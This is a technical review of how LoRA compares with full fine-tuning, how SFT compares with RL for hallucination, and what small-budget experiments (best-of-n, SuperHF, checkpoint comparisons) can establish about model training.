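Nearly every low-budget experiment uses LoRA, while developers of leading models commonly train all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two methods. Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case.

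In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1. The proposed explanation is that RL gives a model very little information to store. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each right-or-wrong grade carries one bit, the run provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

SFT provides information with every token of the expert's answer, so a large dataset can contain more than a small adapter can hold. LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, but learned less efficiently once the adapter ran out of capacity. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full training, and LoRA did worse when researchers attached adapters only to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The best learning rate was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full training,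 so a researcher who copies the learning rate from a paper on full training could badly undertrain the LoRA model.

LoRA can therefore limit the SFT arm without limiting the RL arm, even if both use identical adapters. The effect should be small with 10,000 short expert answers and a high rank. LoRA also uses less compute, about 67% of what full training uses, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments.

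Other researchers are less positive about SFT with LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trails full training by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, when both use the same procedure and 10 to 20 seeds. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes a persistent gap between the two in post-training generally, and proposes training some parts of the network in full. For RL, the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA "surprisingly competitive". The review adds little independent evidence, because it cites the Thinking Machines result and a PPO study that appears to be the 2023 one with three runs per setting.

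These results are all for accuracy, preference ratings or loss on held-out text, and a model can match another on these while inventing facts more often. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), instruction tuning with LoRA changes a model's output probabilities less than full training does, and keeps the model closer to what it learned in pretraining. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* likewise finds that LoRA forgets less. If SFT causes hallucination partly through forgetting, it should cause less with LoRA than with full training, which would shrink any advantage of RL.

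Kaplan and colleagues tested this more directly and found that LoRA helped little. When they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B thousands of new facts, ordinary SFT left its accuracy on held-out facts at 78%. LoRA at several ranks and other ways of restricting changes to the weights left it between 78% and 84%, while self-distillation kept it at 91%.

The choice of layers mattered far more in their experiments. The table shows the results of training different parts of the same network without adapters. The feed-forward layers are the other main part of the network and seem to hold much of its factual knowledge.

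| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, so the training did little damage to old ones. Many LoRA studies have attached adapters only to attention layers, including *SuperHF*, which used rank 4. An SFT arm trained this way may barely learn the unfamiliar facts in its data, and the experiment would then miss much of the harm it was meant to measure. Kaplan and colleagues trained the attention weights themselves, so we can only infer that small adapters behave the same way, but this would be easy to check.

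Using LoRA in every arm therefore treats the methods equally, though it may still favor one of them. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers know little about how the difference between SFT and RL appears in the adapters. A sensible safeguard is to attach adapters to all layers and repeat one SFT run and one RL run with full training on a model small enough to allow it. If the gap in hallucination stays about the same, the LoRA result is more believable.

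### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Memory use grows in proportion to model size, so a model a tenth the size lets researchers test more seeds and settings on the same hardware. Whether the smaller model's results predict those of a larger one depends on what the researchers want to predict.

The direction of a simple effect may carry over to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiments with a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model and found the same overall pattern as with the 1.5B model.

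The ranking of similar methods is less dependable. Santacroce and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA-PPO with Hydra-PPO on two model families, using GPT-4 as the judge. These are the average expected win rates against the other methods on the two datasets they used for both models.

| Model | PPO with LoRA | Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 56.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama 7B | 48.9% | 52.6% |

The 1.3B model did better with separate copies for writing text and judging it, while the 7B model did better with one shared copy. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that a 1.3B model lacks the capacity to do both tasks with the same weights. The two models also come from different families, so size may not be the whole explanation. Still, a team whose hardware could handle only the 1.3B model would have recommended the method that did worse at 7B.

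Testing hallucination on a small model raises a further problem, because the model knows fewer facts. The same 10,000 training questions contain more unfamiliar ones for a 1.4B model than for a 70B model, so SFT on expert answers should encourage the small model to make things up more. In the RL arm, the small model would receive fewer rewards for correct answers, and abstaining would more often earn a higher reward than answering. Both effects could widen the difference between the methods in the small model, so that difference would be weak evidence about a model that knows most of the answers.

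The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment at two or three model sizes and see whether the gap between SFT and RL grows, shrinks or changes sign. With LoRA, models of 1.5B, 4B and 8B parameters would fit a modest budget. But leading models now have more than a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab, over a hundred times as many as the largest of these. A trend across three small models is weak evidence about the gap at that size.

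### What can a small budget still settle?

The useful experiment that needs the least compute involves no training. Some open projects release a checkpoint after each training stage, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Tulu 3, starting with SFT. An 8B checkpoint takes up 16 GB of GPU memory during inference, so a researcher with one gaming GPU can ask every checkpoint the same 3,000 questions and compare the answers question by question. The comparison shows whether hallucination rose or fell during RL in that recipe, but not what more SFT would have done instead. Each stage is also a single training run with its own data.

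A researcher who wants to study a reward can let the model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-$n$ sampling, and it imitates the first part of what RL does, which is to favor answers that the reward prefers. Suppose a model doesn't know a birthday and abstains 10% of the time. If the reward puts "I don't know" above every wrong date, the best of 16 answers will be an abstention with a probability of

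$$1-0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

If the reward model scores any confident date higher than an abstention, abstentions practically disappear. A few hours of sampling can therefore show that a reward model encourages guessing, before anyone spends weeks on RL with it.

Best-of-$n$ can't show what a model learns from one question and applies to another, or what it forgets. It also underestimates changes to rare behavior. If a model abstains 1% of the time, a set of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of including an abstention, while repeated rounds of RL could build on those few cases. Mukobi and colleagues found best-of-16 competitive with some trained models, but both of their training methods clearly beat it on reward when training started from an instruction-tuned model.

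*SuperHF* describes a method between best-of-$n$ and RL. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and one step of supervised training makes that answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The updated model then answers the next prompt. The method needs no critic, and switching off the LoRA adapter recovers the reference model.

In the same kind of sweep in which most RLHF runs failed, 85% of the SuperHF runs increased the reward. Once Mukobi and colleagues had found good settings for both methods, 20 seeds of each were about equally stable, so the difficulty with RLHF was finding those settings. SuperHF reduces human effort and failed runs more than GPU time, since a SuperHF run took about six times as long as an RLHF run.

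SuperHF is useful for studying hallucination because it separates two things that RL combines. Comparing it with SFT on other people's answers tests whether training on the model's own scored answers helps. Comparing it with PPO tests whether the RL update adds anything, including by making bad answers less likely. Mukobi and colleagues ran all three methods and reported multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA. The second column of results shows how much probability each model put on true options. The last three models appear to have started from Alpaca.

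| Model | Picked the right option | Probability on true options |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 22.8% | 36.1% |
| RLHF | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| SuperHF | 26.1% | 40.3% |

The RLHF and SuperHF scores are well within each other's margin of error, so there is no evidence here that PPO added any benefit beyond the reward model's. SFT scored somewhat lower, possibly because most of the preferred answers it copied were, as Mukobi and colleagues describe them, quite bad. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how often a model makes things up.

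Their calibration results on a general knowledge exam suggest that RLHF and SuperHF may differ. The instruction-tuned model they started from had a calibration error of 0.0081, which RLHF raised to 0.0102 and SuperHF lowered to 0.0050. A better-calibrated model has better information for deciding when to abstain, but neither model had learned to use it for that.

If the budget does allow some RL, using LoRA with the same rank, layers and precision in every arm avoids the problem with mismatched formats. It also saves memory during testing, because one copy of the base model can answer questions with each adapter in turn. The experimenter must still choose which difference to look for. With three seeds per arm and a spread of 3 points between seeds, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9 points. That is too insensitive to determine whether RL beats SFT by 3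 points, but more than enough to detect effects like those of TruthRL, where changing the reward for abstention moved the share of wrong answers by more than 40 points.

A team with one GPU could therefore predict in advance that, for one named 4B model trained with LoRA on 2,000 short questions, RL with a penalty for wrong answers will give a wrong-answer rate at least 10 points lower than SFT that uses the same checks. Unlike most of the cut-down comparisons, this test could show its claim to be false, though its result might not hold for long answers, full training or larger models.
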